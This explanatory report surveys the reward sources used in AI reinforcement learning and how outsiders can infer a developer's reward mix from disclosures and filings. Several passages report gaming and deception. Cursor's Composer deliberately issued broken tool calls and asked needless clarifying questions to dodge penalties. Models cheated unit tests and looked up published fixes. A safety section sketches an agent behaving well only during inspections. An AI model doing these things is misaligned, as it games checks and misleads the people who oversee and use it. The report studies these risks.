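# Observable indicators of the mix of reward sources in frontier AI training

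## What are reward sources, and why does their mix matter?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model makes several attempts at a task, something scores them, and a training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Whatever produces the score is the *reward source*. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, it may be a software test, a human rater, a second language model with a marking scheme, a user's reaction, or a result in the outside world such as a sale. Developers usually combine several sources, and the share each contributes is the *reward mix*. They rarely publish it, so outsiders have to infer it from what companies disclose and how their models behave.

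### From pretraining to a single update

Training starts with pretraining, where a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks. All later training is called post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. OpenAI trained it on example answers written by people, built a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. By 2024 developers had added reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning central to its R1 model.

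The reinforcement learning stage has since become long and expensive. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a recipe in which each doubling of training kept adding roughly the same improvement (log-linear gains). Microsoft's newer training software supports runs of several weeks or months across thousands of chips, according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft steps up efforts to build advanced AI models* (2026).

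In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on short programming problems, each with five unit tests. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output. The reward was the fraction of tests the program passed, so it could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Suppose the problem is to return the second-largest number in a list.

1. **Attempt.** The model writes four programs. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
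2. **Score.** The tests run on each program and give 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.6.
3. **Update.** A common method subtracts the average from each score, which leaves +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. The training program then changes the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the best program becomes slightly more probable and the worst slightly less.

The updated model then makes new attempts, and the loop repeats. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on 123 competition problems rose from 32% to about 39%.

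If all four programs had scored the same, every difference would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Developers therefore want tasks that the model solves occasionally. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and training-task start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, and were told that the minimum is about one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

The score also doesn't depend on how a program produced its outputs. A program that stored the five expected outputs would score 1.0, and the update would strengthen that trick as much as a real solution. Researchers call this reward hacking, and every reward source has its own version of it.

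### Five reward sources

| Reward source | What produces the score | Typical speed | How a model can game it | Closed or open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A program: unit tests, a known answer, a proof checker | Seconds to minutes | Write code that fits only the tests; find the answer in a stray file | Closed |
| Preference | Hired raters compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices | Weeks to collect comparisons, then seconds per score | Flattery, length, a confident tone | Closed |
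| Rubric | A language model grades the answer against written criteria | Seconds to minutes | Assert that the work meets each criterion; exploit the grader's tastes | Closed |
| Live-use | Users of a deployed product: ratings, accepted edits, return visits | Minutes to weeks | Please or hook users without helping them | Open-world |
| Outcome | A result outside the training system: a sale, a laboratory measurement | Hours to years | Mislead the people involved; corrupt the measurement; push costs onto others | Open-world |

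A reward is closed if the developer's training system computes it without outside input, and open-world if it depends on users or outside events. A practical test for a closed reward is whether the system could still compute it if every user and customer disappeared.

A training task can come from live use even when its score does not, and only the source of the score decides the category of reward. Cursor, a coding-tool company that also updates its model from live use, can build training tasks from user data, as Barber and Denain note. A developer in that position might take a session in which a programmer fixed a bug, copy the code as it stood before the fix, and write tests that only a repaired version passes. The score would then come from a verifier in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, so by the overnight test this is closed reward. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing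 machine* describes something similar for business customers, whose records of completed work feed private "training gyms". The company calls this reinforcement learning in "real-world environments", which an outsider could easily misread as open-world reward.

Some rewards don't fit any category in the table. Chen and colleagues had no answer key for arithmetic, so they gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched the model's own most common answer and 0 to the rest. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to about 95%. This reward is closed, but it involves no independent check, human, grading model, user or outcome. The five sources are a working classification, and the distinction between closed and open-world rewards is firmer than the distinctions within each group.

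### Three ways to measure a mix

"A tenth of the training used live-use reward" could mean a tenth of the tasks, of the attempts or of the compute (the processing work used in training), and these shares can be very different. For example, an invented run has 950 maths questions, scored by a verifier, and 50 advertising campaigns, scored by actual sales. Campaigns cost money, so the developer allows only four attempts at each, but every attempt involves hours of reading and revising.

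| | Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Compute units per attempt | Total compute units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, verifier reward | 950 | 12 | 11,400 | 1 | 11,400 |
| Campaigns, outcome reward | 50 | 4 | 200 | 38 | 7,600 |
| Campaigns' share | 5% | | 1.7% | | 40% |

In the same run, outcome rewards account for 5% of tasks, under 2% of attempts and 40% of compute, so the developer could truthfully report any of these figures as their share of training.

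A 38-fold gap between attempts is realistic. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of one million attempts from one day of a production run. The median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 for maths and science, and 93 for software engineering, where the model typically took 249 turns of acting and reading the result. Minutes are only a rough guide to compute, since an agent spends some of that time waiting for other programs. Still, anyone who counted tasks in that run would badly misjudge where the effort went.

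None of the shares measures influence on the finished model either. Tasks that the model always fails use up compute without changing the model. A single attempt can also carry more than one score. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* describes safety rewards and capability rewards in the same reinforcement learning loop. In the 2026 recipe that Lambert outlines, developers train several specialist models and then teach one final model to match them. A reward source that shaped only one specialist would affect the released model indirectly, and a tally of the last training run would miss it.

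### The forecast of an "era of experience"

The number is still worth having, partly because researchers disagree about where further progress will come from. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that data from agents' own experience will eventually dwarf the human data that today's systems use. They object that current rewards rest on human "prejudgement", meaning that an expert rates an action before anyone has seen what it leads to. A model that learns from such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters underestimate.

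Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. A language tutor's reward could come from the student's exam results, and a health assistant's from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report an effect. For example, feedback on a cake is grounded if it comes from someone who ate it, but not if it comes from an expert who only judged the recipe. To keep such an agent useful, Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that chooses and weights signals to suit the user's goal, and uses the user's satisfaction to check that choice.

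Grounded rewards need not be open-world. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* includes among its examples the strength of a material as measured in a simulator. Its best evidence that the shift has begun is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working against a formal proof checker. The simulator and the proof checker both give closed rewards, so a developer could go a long way towards the era of experience without using any scores from users or customers. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, may do so. In its announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investor Sequoia Capital promises agents that learn purely from an environment, with no pretraining and no human data. That environment could be a simulator or the real world.

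Sutton and his co-founder Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's October 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning after release.

The opposing view is that developers should build more and better simulations, because they are fast and cheap and have worked. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, interprets the history of language models as a progression towards carefully built training environments, and expects robotics to follow. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the robotics company Figure collected years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours, after which its real robot walked without further adjustment. Code and mathematics also suit simulation, because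 a programming language follows the same rules in training as in use.

Lee's conclusion is more pessimistic. Engineers can simulate a floor because it doesn't respond to a robot. A hammer in the hand is harder to simulate, people are harder still, and almost every white-collar job involves other people. Roboticists call the loss of skill when a robot moves from simulation to the real world the sim-to-real gap. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks a lasting gap is possible but unlikely. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he points out that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

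Both men would have predicted the great advances in code and mathematics, so those advances don't show who is right. Jobs that involve many clients and colleagues are a better test. If models get good at these jobs after training only in simulated offices, developers will have little reason to pay for slow, messy reward signals from the real world. Otherwise, the open-world share of the mix will probably grow.

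### The safety argument

The mix also matters because different rewards may produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Some people worried about AI safety argue that long-horizon reward from real outcomes favours strategic deception more than sandboxed tasks do. A coding sandbox usually contains nobody to deceive. But suppose an agent runs a shop for three months and its reward is the profit. Profit depends on what customers, suppliers and the owner believe, so misleading them can increase the reward. Because the horizon is long, an agent that behaves well during the owner's inspections and cuts corners afterwards may also outscore one that cuts corners from the first day. The developer sees a profit figure but has no answer key to check it against.

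Silver and Sutton concede part of this, writing that agents that pursue long-term goals in the world give people fewer chances to step in and so require a high degree of trust. They also see benefits, since an agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change course, and people could correct a faulty reward function bit by bit. That correction depends on people noticing the fault, which successful deception would prevent.

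But sandboxed verifiers can teach cheating as well. Interviewees told Barber and Denain about models that search for a published solution or look ahead to later versions of the code that already contain the fix. How much this matters depends on whether developers can train it away. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an Alignment Forum response to Silver and Sutton, predicts that they can. It treats the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, as a minor flaw in the training set-up, because a developer can penalise flagrant lying just as it rewards a correct maths answer. Its larger concern is future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a far more central role. The interviews only partly support the prediction. Models had become better behaved over the preceding year, but interviewees still named resistance to reward hacking as the most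 important quality of a training task.

We don't yet know whether models that learn to fool test programs also become more willing to fool people. We also don't know how much of the danger comes from rewarding open-world outcomes and how much comes from long tasks. The two often go together, but a closed task such as a sandboxed software project can run for days, and an open-world reward such as a user's thumbs-up can arrive in seconds. To separate their effects, researchers could train two copies of one model on tasks of equal length, one with closed reward and one with open-world reward, and count how often each deceives people.

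### Indicators and likelihood ratios

An indicator is something an outsider can observe that is more probable under one reward mix than another, such as a clause in a privacy policy, a job advertisement or a behaviour of a released model. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose 60% of developers who train on live-use reward advertise for engineers to process user feedback, and 20% of other developers do too, perhaps for ordinary product improvement. Such an advertisement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 (60% divided by 20%) in favour of live-use reward. A ratio of 1 would provide no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 would be evidence against the hypothesis. A ratio of 3 triples the odds of live-use reward, so the resulting probability also depends on how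 plausible live-use reward was before anyone saw the advertisement.

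## Which developers say they train on live use?

A developer's detailed account of how it trains on live use is strong evidence that it does, because a company that doesn't would have little reason to publish one. The fullest account so far comes from Cursor and covers Composer, its own coding model, which reads files, edits code and runs commands for programmers.

### How Cursor updates Composer every five hours

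Cursor calls its method "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning). In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours.

1. **Serve.** Cursor puts the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) into the live product, where programmers use it for ordinary work.
2. **Collect.** Software in the editor records how users respond. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.
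3. **Score.** Cursor's data systems turn those responses into rewards.
4. **Update.** The training program adjusts the model's weights to favour behaviour that users responded to well.
5. **Test.** Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its own test suites to check that nothing important has become worse.
6. **Redeploy.** If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and the cycle starts again.

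This is live-use reward in the full sense, since the loop would have nothing to score without users. It is also online reinforcement learning. The speed matters because an update strengthens or weakens the current model's behaviors, and data from an older version may reflect behaviors the current model no longer has. Researchers call data from the current model "on-policy".

Feedback from live use is noisy even when the data is fresh. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied infrastructure for training the later Composer 2, compares it with simulated tasks in Sequoia Capital's interview about that training, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A developer can compare many attempts at the same simulated task, but a real user makes a request once. If that user is unhappy, the model may have done badly, or the request may have been impossible to fulfil. Dzhulgakov adds that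 a failed live attempt annoys a customer, whereas a failed simulation wastes some computer time.

Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. Live training of Composer 1.5 produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
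| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The two measures of user reaction are also close to what the training loop presumably rewards, so they mainly show that training increased what it rewarded. Blind reviews of the code by outside programmers would be better evidence of quality. It would also help to know how much Cursor could have gained by using the same compute for more simulated training.

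Simulated training is still the main method, even at Cursor. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that live training is currently inefficient because chips sit idle for long stretches. It also can't build a model from scratch, since people won't use a bad model and so give it no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Dzhulgakov called the live stage the "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped it would one day be a larger part of training. Neither said how much of the reward mix it makes up.

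Cursor trains on live use because a simulated programmer is much harder to build than a simulated computer, the same obstacle Lee described for office work. Cassano also said the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks to get a better reward.

### The exploits that Composer learned

Reward hacking still occurred when Cursor trained Composer on live use. Composer often has to issue tool calls, which instruct another program to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue them on purpose when it was likely to fail.

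For illustration, suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average (0.2 − 0.8). A broken call earned 0 because Cursor discarded the example, so the model did better by making a broken call than by attempting the task. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage excessive ones. The rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

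Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain if they don't get what they want. This is plausible for failures that users can see, but less convincing for code that works today and causes trouble in six months, because users react long before the trouble appears. Jackson and colleagues also say the reward must truly capture what users want, which it did not do in either exploit.

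### Tab, an earlier and simpler loop

Cursor had already used live training for Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the system handles more than 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update.

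They explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make no suggestion below that point. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

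The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users accepted 25 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 25 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 75 to about 54. This helps users who find bad suggestions distracting, but the improvement is in withholding suggestions that users would reject, and the figures don't show that Tab became better at writing code.

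Training that penalizes failed attempts but not inaction favours doing less. This happened in much the same way with Tab and Composer, though Cursor wanted that behaviour in Tab and had to train it out of Composer.

### Echo learns from users without a reward

A system can also learn a lot from live use without any live-use reward. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in CodeBuddy, a coding product of the Chinese company Tencent. It had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each generated an average of 273 requests for code suggestions a day.

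When a request arrives, Echo records the code immediately before and after the user's cursor. It then monitors the gap between them until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The code in the gap at that point is the user's own solution. A language model trims it to the length of a sensible suggestion, and another check removes faulty code, passwords and other unsuitable material. Tencent then trains its model to reproduce the result.

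This last step is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. It raises the probability of the code the user ended up with. The training formula doesn't include the model's own suggestion, so nothing scores it. The main experiment used a fixed set of 50,000 examples and a model of about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent's staff and from 25.0% to 37.6% among outside users, so the model hadn't merely learned the habits of one company's programmers. But an acceptance rate can also rise simply because a model offers less, as Tab shows, although Dong and colleagues call such measures "un-gamifiable". Among staff, the acceptance rate rose by 39% in relative terms while the AI-written share of their code rose by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the newer model probably made fewer or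 shorter suggestions as well as better ones.

Echo's 50,000 training examples contribute nothing to the reward mix. Echo would still look like live training to most outsiders, because Tencent collects what users do, trains on it and releases a better product.

### Four claims that sound alike

Public discussion often runs together four different practices, all of which people describe as an AI "learning from its users".

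| Claim | What the developer does | Do the weights change? | Is there a live-use reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on user data | Uses conversations, code or corrections as training material | Yes | Not necessarily; Echo has none |
| Using reactions as reward | Turns ratings or behaviour into scores, perhaps months later | Yes | Yes |
| Training online on reactions | Scores fresh attempts by the current model and repeats the loop | Yes, often within hours | Yes; Tab and Composer are examples |
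| Memory | Saves notes about a user and shows them to the model later | No | No |

Online training on reactions implies using reactions as reward, which implies training on user data, but the reverse implications don't hold. An assistant can have memory without any of these. For instance, an advertisement for the assistant Grok Bot on Patel's podcast describes how it consults a file of the user's preferences before it suggests edits to a recording. An assistant that does this can seem to know its user better every week without any change to its weights.

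News about user data usually concerns only the broadest of these claims. One example is The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Even if the data did reach SpaceX for training, we still wouldn't know whether anyone's reaction had been used as a reward. A company could use the same files for pretraining, as example answers, or to build sandboxed tasks with unit tests.

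"Continual learning" is an especially ambiguous term. Cursor's loop fits a literal definition, because the weights keep changing after release in response to new experience. But Beren Millidge of Zyphra still described continual learning as an unsolved problem in his September 2026 conversation with Patel. Researchers often use the term for something more ambitious, such as an agent that learns a new job from its own experience, as a new employee does. Cursor combines the reactions of a huge number of users to make small improvements to one product. A laboratory could therefore truthfully say it hasn't solved continual learning while still training on plenty of reward from live use.

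### What the large laboratories have disclosed

In March 2025 a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked, in *how much do frontier llms code and browse while in training*, whether any major developer connected its models to the internet during training. OpenAI answered for its own models in October 2026, when it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved this training to offline environments.

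*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now browse and search a stored copy of the web in all their training. This restriction will stay until better safeguards exist. Isolation isn't complete, because tests still need some outside connections to run and to let staff monitor them.

Under the rule, a model in such a run can't list a product on a real marketplace and be rewarded for the sale, or post an article and be rewarded for its readership. OpenAI could only simulate those results. The announcement is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's current frontier training doesn't reward models for the outcomes of live actions.

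An offline rule is much weaker evidence about users. OpenAI could collect thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT, train a reward model to predict them, and run that model inside the sealed system. The judgements would come from live use, but the system could keep computing scores without any more user input. This kind of reward falls between closed-world and open-world, and an offline rule does not prevent it. The possibility is realistic, since OpenAI has acknowledged using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in a 2025 update of GPT-4o.

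A loop like Composer's would be harder to reconcile with the rule, because customers have to use the checkpoint that the developer is training. OpenAI notes that its research settings differ from customers' use of released models, partly because models in development may not have completed their safety training. OpenAI could still run such a loop after releasing a model, and the announcement about frontier training doesn't address that case.

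The change also does not show that OpenAI used open-world reward before October. A model can read a live web page and still be scored against a stored answer key, which is closed reward. Live internet access makes open-world reward possible, but a developer may provide that access only to let the model practise searching.

Constantin reports that Anthropic made a similar-sounding change on 9 October, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Evaluations measure a model and don't necessarily update it, so this change has almost no bearing on Anthropic's reward mix.

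SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that makes the Grok models, now has the most obvious route to live training. In July, Moon (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 was the first model the unit had trained with Cursor (*SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX later completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. By December, Cursor's product was called Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

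A frontier developer thus owns a working system for live-use reward and a large supply of programmers' reactions. The purchase makes it more plausible that Grok is trained on live use, but the phrase "trained with Cursor" doesn't establish this. Cursor could have contributed code, simulated environments or engineers experienced in reinforcement learning, and all of Grok 4.5's rewards could have come from unit tests.

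The purchase also shows why developers with popular products of their own have better access to live-use reward than developers that mainly sell model access to other companies. Grok Build still offers OpenAI's models alongside SpaceX's own. When a programmer there keeps or deletes code from an OpenAI model, the editor's owner is in the best position to record it. A company that supplies only the model may see the next request without learning whether the programmer kept the code.

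Meta researchers have published a study that used people's reactions to an assistant as a reward. The study shows interest and ability, but doesn't reveal how Meta trains its main models. Echo shows that Tencent trained a small code-completion model on users' corrections, but not how Tencent or other Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, train their largest models. Whether Google trains on live use is also an open question.

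In Cursor's Tab post, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers. They know the field, but they were describing competitors from outside while explaining what made their own product unusual. Their remark also predates Cursor's live training of Composer, so it is weak evidence of practice at the end of 2026.

### Release dates as a clue

The same post contrasts Cursor's frequent updates with the industry's habit of releasing a named model every few months. The release schedule may not be a reliable test for online training on users' reactions, even though such training can't work unless new checkpoints reach users quickly.

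Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of developers that run an online loop change their deployed weights at least weekly, and that 15% of other developers do so for different reasons, such as repairing a fault or adding more simulated training. Changes at least weekly would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of an online loop (90% divided by 15%). Less frequent changes would have a ratio of about 0.12 (10% divided by 85%), which is good evidence against one.

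But the test works only for *online* training. A developer that trains twice a year on stored ratings has the same release schedule as one that ignores ratings, so a slow schedule can't rule out a large share of live-use reward.

Outsiders may also misjudge how often a developer updates its model. Cursor shipped its frequent updates behind Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user, and a developer can test a new checkpoint on a small fraction of its traffic without announcing it. Conversely, a product can change overnight because the developer rewrote its standing instructions and left the weights the same.

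The clue will probably weaken as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future users to return only every few hours or less often, and to judge the whole job when they do. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening its cycle for now but would have to lengthen it later. A developer that trains on week-long live tasks could therefore release models on an ordinary schedule.

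### How much silence is worth

Companies may keep quiet about live-use reward because it may give them an advantage over competitors, or because customers may dislike having their behaviour train a product. Cursor published its exploits and their fixes, but Cassano wouldn't describe the reward signal in Composer's training when Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked about it.

Suppose 30% of developers that use live-use reward announce it, and no other developer does. An announcement would then prove that a developer uses it. Silence would have a probability of 70% if the developer uses such reward and 100% if it doesn't, for a likelihood ratio of 0.7, so someone who began at 50% should drop only to about 41%. Silence would be stronger evidence if most developers that use live-use reward announced it, as Cursor did, but one company's announcement is little reason to assume that most would.

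An explicit denial can be much stronger evidence, depending on its wording. "We do not train on your conversations" would rule out live-use reward from those conversations, though perhaps only for customers whose contracts contain the promise. "We do not update our models in real time" would rule out a loop like Composer's, but not a reward model trained on a year of thumbs-up ratings.

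## What must developers reveal in law, contracts and filings?

EU law requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training data, privacy law requires terms for users, and a company that sells shares to the public must file a prospectus. These documents deserve more trust than marketing because regulators can fine a company for misleading statements and investors can sue over them. But the documents were designed to cover copyright, privacy and finances, and none specifically requires developers to disclose what produces the reward.

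### The EU form

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. Companies fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers all of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, so it includes reinforcement learning data. But the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, and it doesn't require developers to disclose how much each data source contributed. Developers mostly tick yes/no boxes and add short descriptions.

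| Reward source | Nearest entry in the form | What else would justify the same "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | None for the score; the tasks count as public, private, synthetic or other data | – |
| Preference | Other sources, which include "human generated data through reinforcement learning" | Example answers by hired experts; scanned books |
| Rubric | Synthetic data, which includes "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" | Machine-written text for pretraining; copying a stronger model's answers |
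| Live-use | User data | Pretraining on chats; example answers; tasks built from users' code |
| Outcome | Possibly other sources | As for preference |

The form mentions reinforcement learning twice, but only as an example within a broader category. A developer would tick "Yes" for synthetic data whether it generated a few maths exercises or used a language model to grade every attempt. A developer that took nearly all its reward from unit tests could complete the form without revealing this.

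In the entry closest to online learning, next to the latest date of data collection, developers must indicate whether they continuously train the model on new data after that date. A developer running a loop like Cursor's would have to answer "Yes" and revise its summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. Tencent would also have to answer "Yes" for Echo if it kept Echo running on new data, even though Echo has no reward.

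The user-data entry also has gaps because it excludes customer data that a developer uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose. The private "training gyms" that Microsoft builds from business customers' records probably wouldn't appear there. Whether data belongs in the entry also depends on who owns the product that collected it. If SpaceX trains Grok on Cursor sessions, they count as user data now that SpaceX owns Cursor, but they would have counted as a private third-party dataset when Cursor was independent.

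### Who has filed

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The enforcement deadline made a large difference. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that developers were buying time until enforcement began. By 7 August, Blankvoort's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).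 The lab's later tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counts 80 summaries and 46 models that still lack one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Companies that file only when they face a fine will probably write the legal minimum, and judging by the tracker's grades, they have. OpenAI's summaries get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's get C and D+. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, an open model, gets A and A+. Some answers barely relate to the question. In a summary-like document for its Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying it follows the law on personal information, and Blankvoort and colleagues found that the company gave no details on user data.

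Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out that nobody outside the company audits the ticks either. The AI Office could change that. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The program that computes a reward is source code, so an evaluator might learn far more than any summary contains. However, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and what it learns there may never reach the public.

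### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has unusually direct wording about reinforcement learning. Anthropic lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both the model's training text and its training images. This is good evidence of a preference reward, though the preferences could have come from hired raters, users, Anthropic's staff or another model.

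Further down, Anthropic answers "Yes" to both questions about user data. It says it may train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send feedback, for instance through the thumbs buttons. One field of the summary therefore mentions preference data in reinforcement learning and another mentions thumbs ratings, but nothing connects the two. Anthropic may well turn the ratings into rewards, since they are an obvious kind of preference data. But the summary would be just as accurate if hired raters supplied all the comparisons and Anthropic used the thumbs ratings only to find conversations worth studying.

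Anthropic also says it may use data from employees' work with internal-only models. This is an overlooked source of reward from live use. Employees use a model for real work and notice when it fails, and Anthropic doesn't need the public's permission to learn from their reactions.

OpenAI's answers are more puzzling. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company answers "No" to training on interactions with "the AI model" and "Yes" to training on data from its other products. It lists those products as ChatGPT and Codex, although people use both mainly to interact with AI models. Maynard interprets similar answers for GPT-5.5 to mean that OpenAI uses product data but not logs of conversations with models. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation, which refers to people's "interactions" with these products.

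"The AI model" more naturally means the particular model in the summary. OpenAI completed the Astra summary the day before release, when the public had not yet used the model, so a "No" was almost inevitable. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is more informative, because OpenAI wrote it more than seven months after that model's release and still answered "No". If this reading is right, OpenAI did not run a loop like Composer's on GPT-5.2, but it could have trained GPT-5.2 on reactions to earlier models. OpenAI may instead regard ChatGPT as a product separate from the model inside it, in which case the "No" doesn't rule out a loop that runs through ChatGPT.

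The two OpenAI summaries are otherwise nearly identical in the fields relevant to reward. Both describe work by "experienced professionals" who created data to represent real office work. That data could be example answers, graded tasks or both. Neither summary mentions reinforcement learning, although OpenAI certainly used it. The system card for Astra refers to OpenAI's "grading during reinforcement learning". The absence of a particular reward from a summary is therefore almost no evidence that the developer did not use it.

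### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets. Among other things, they must describe the types of labels in the data and say whether it includes personal information, whether collection is ongoing, and whether they used synthetic data. The law has much in common with the EU form, and CSPLA (2024), a French advisory council on copyright, included it as an annex to a report on that form.

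Of the fields in an AB 2013 statement, labels bear most directly on reward, since a thumbs-up or a rater's choice is a label on an answer. But developers also label documents by topic, language and quality, and they can describe all these labels in general terms. A score that a unit test produces during training may not belong to any dataset, so developers may not have to disclose verifiers under this law, as with the EU form. A statement could show that a developer holds human ratings without showing whether it trained a reward model on them.

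### What users agree to

Consumer terms set out what a company may do with chats. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* allowed training on chats only if the user had sent feedback, had opted in, or had triggered a flag for breaking the rules. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a switch to an opt-out system. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that the new terms took effect on 25 September and allow training unless a user turns it off. Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* reports that the permission covers new chats and coding sessions, and that Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user doesn't opt out.

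This change greatly increased the supply of data but had less effect on the data that most resembles a reward. Anthropic could already train on thumbs ratings under the old terms, and under the new ones it may still process feedback from people who opt out. The change mostly added ordinary conversations without ratings. Anthropic could still derive a reward from these, as Cursor does when a user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, but they have many other uses.

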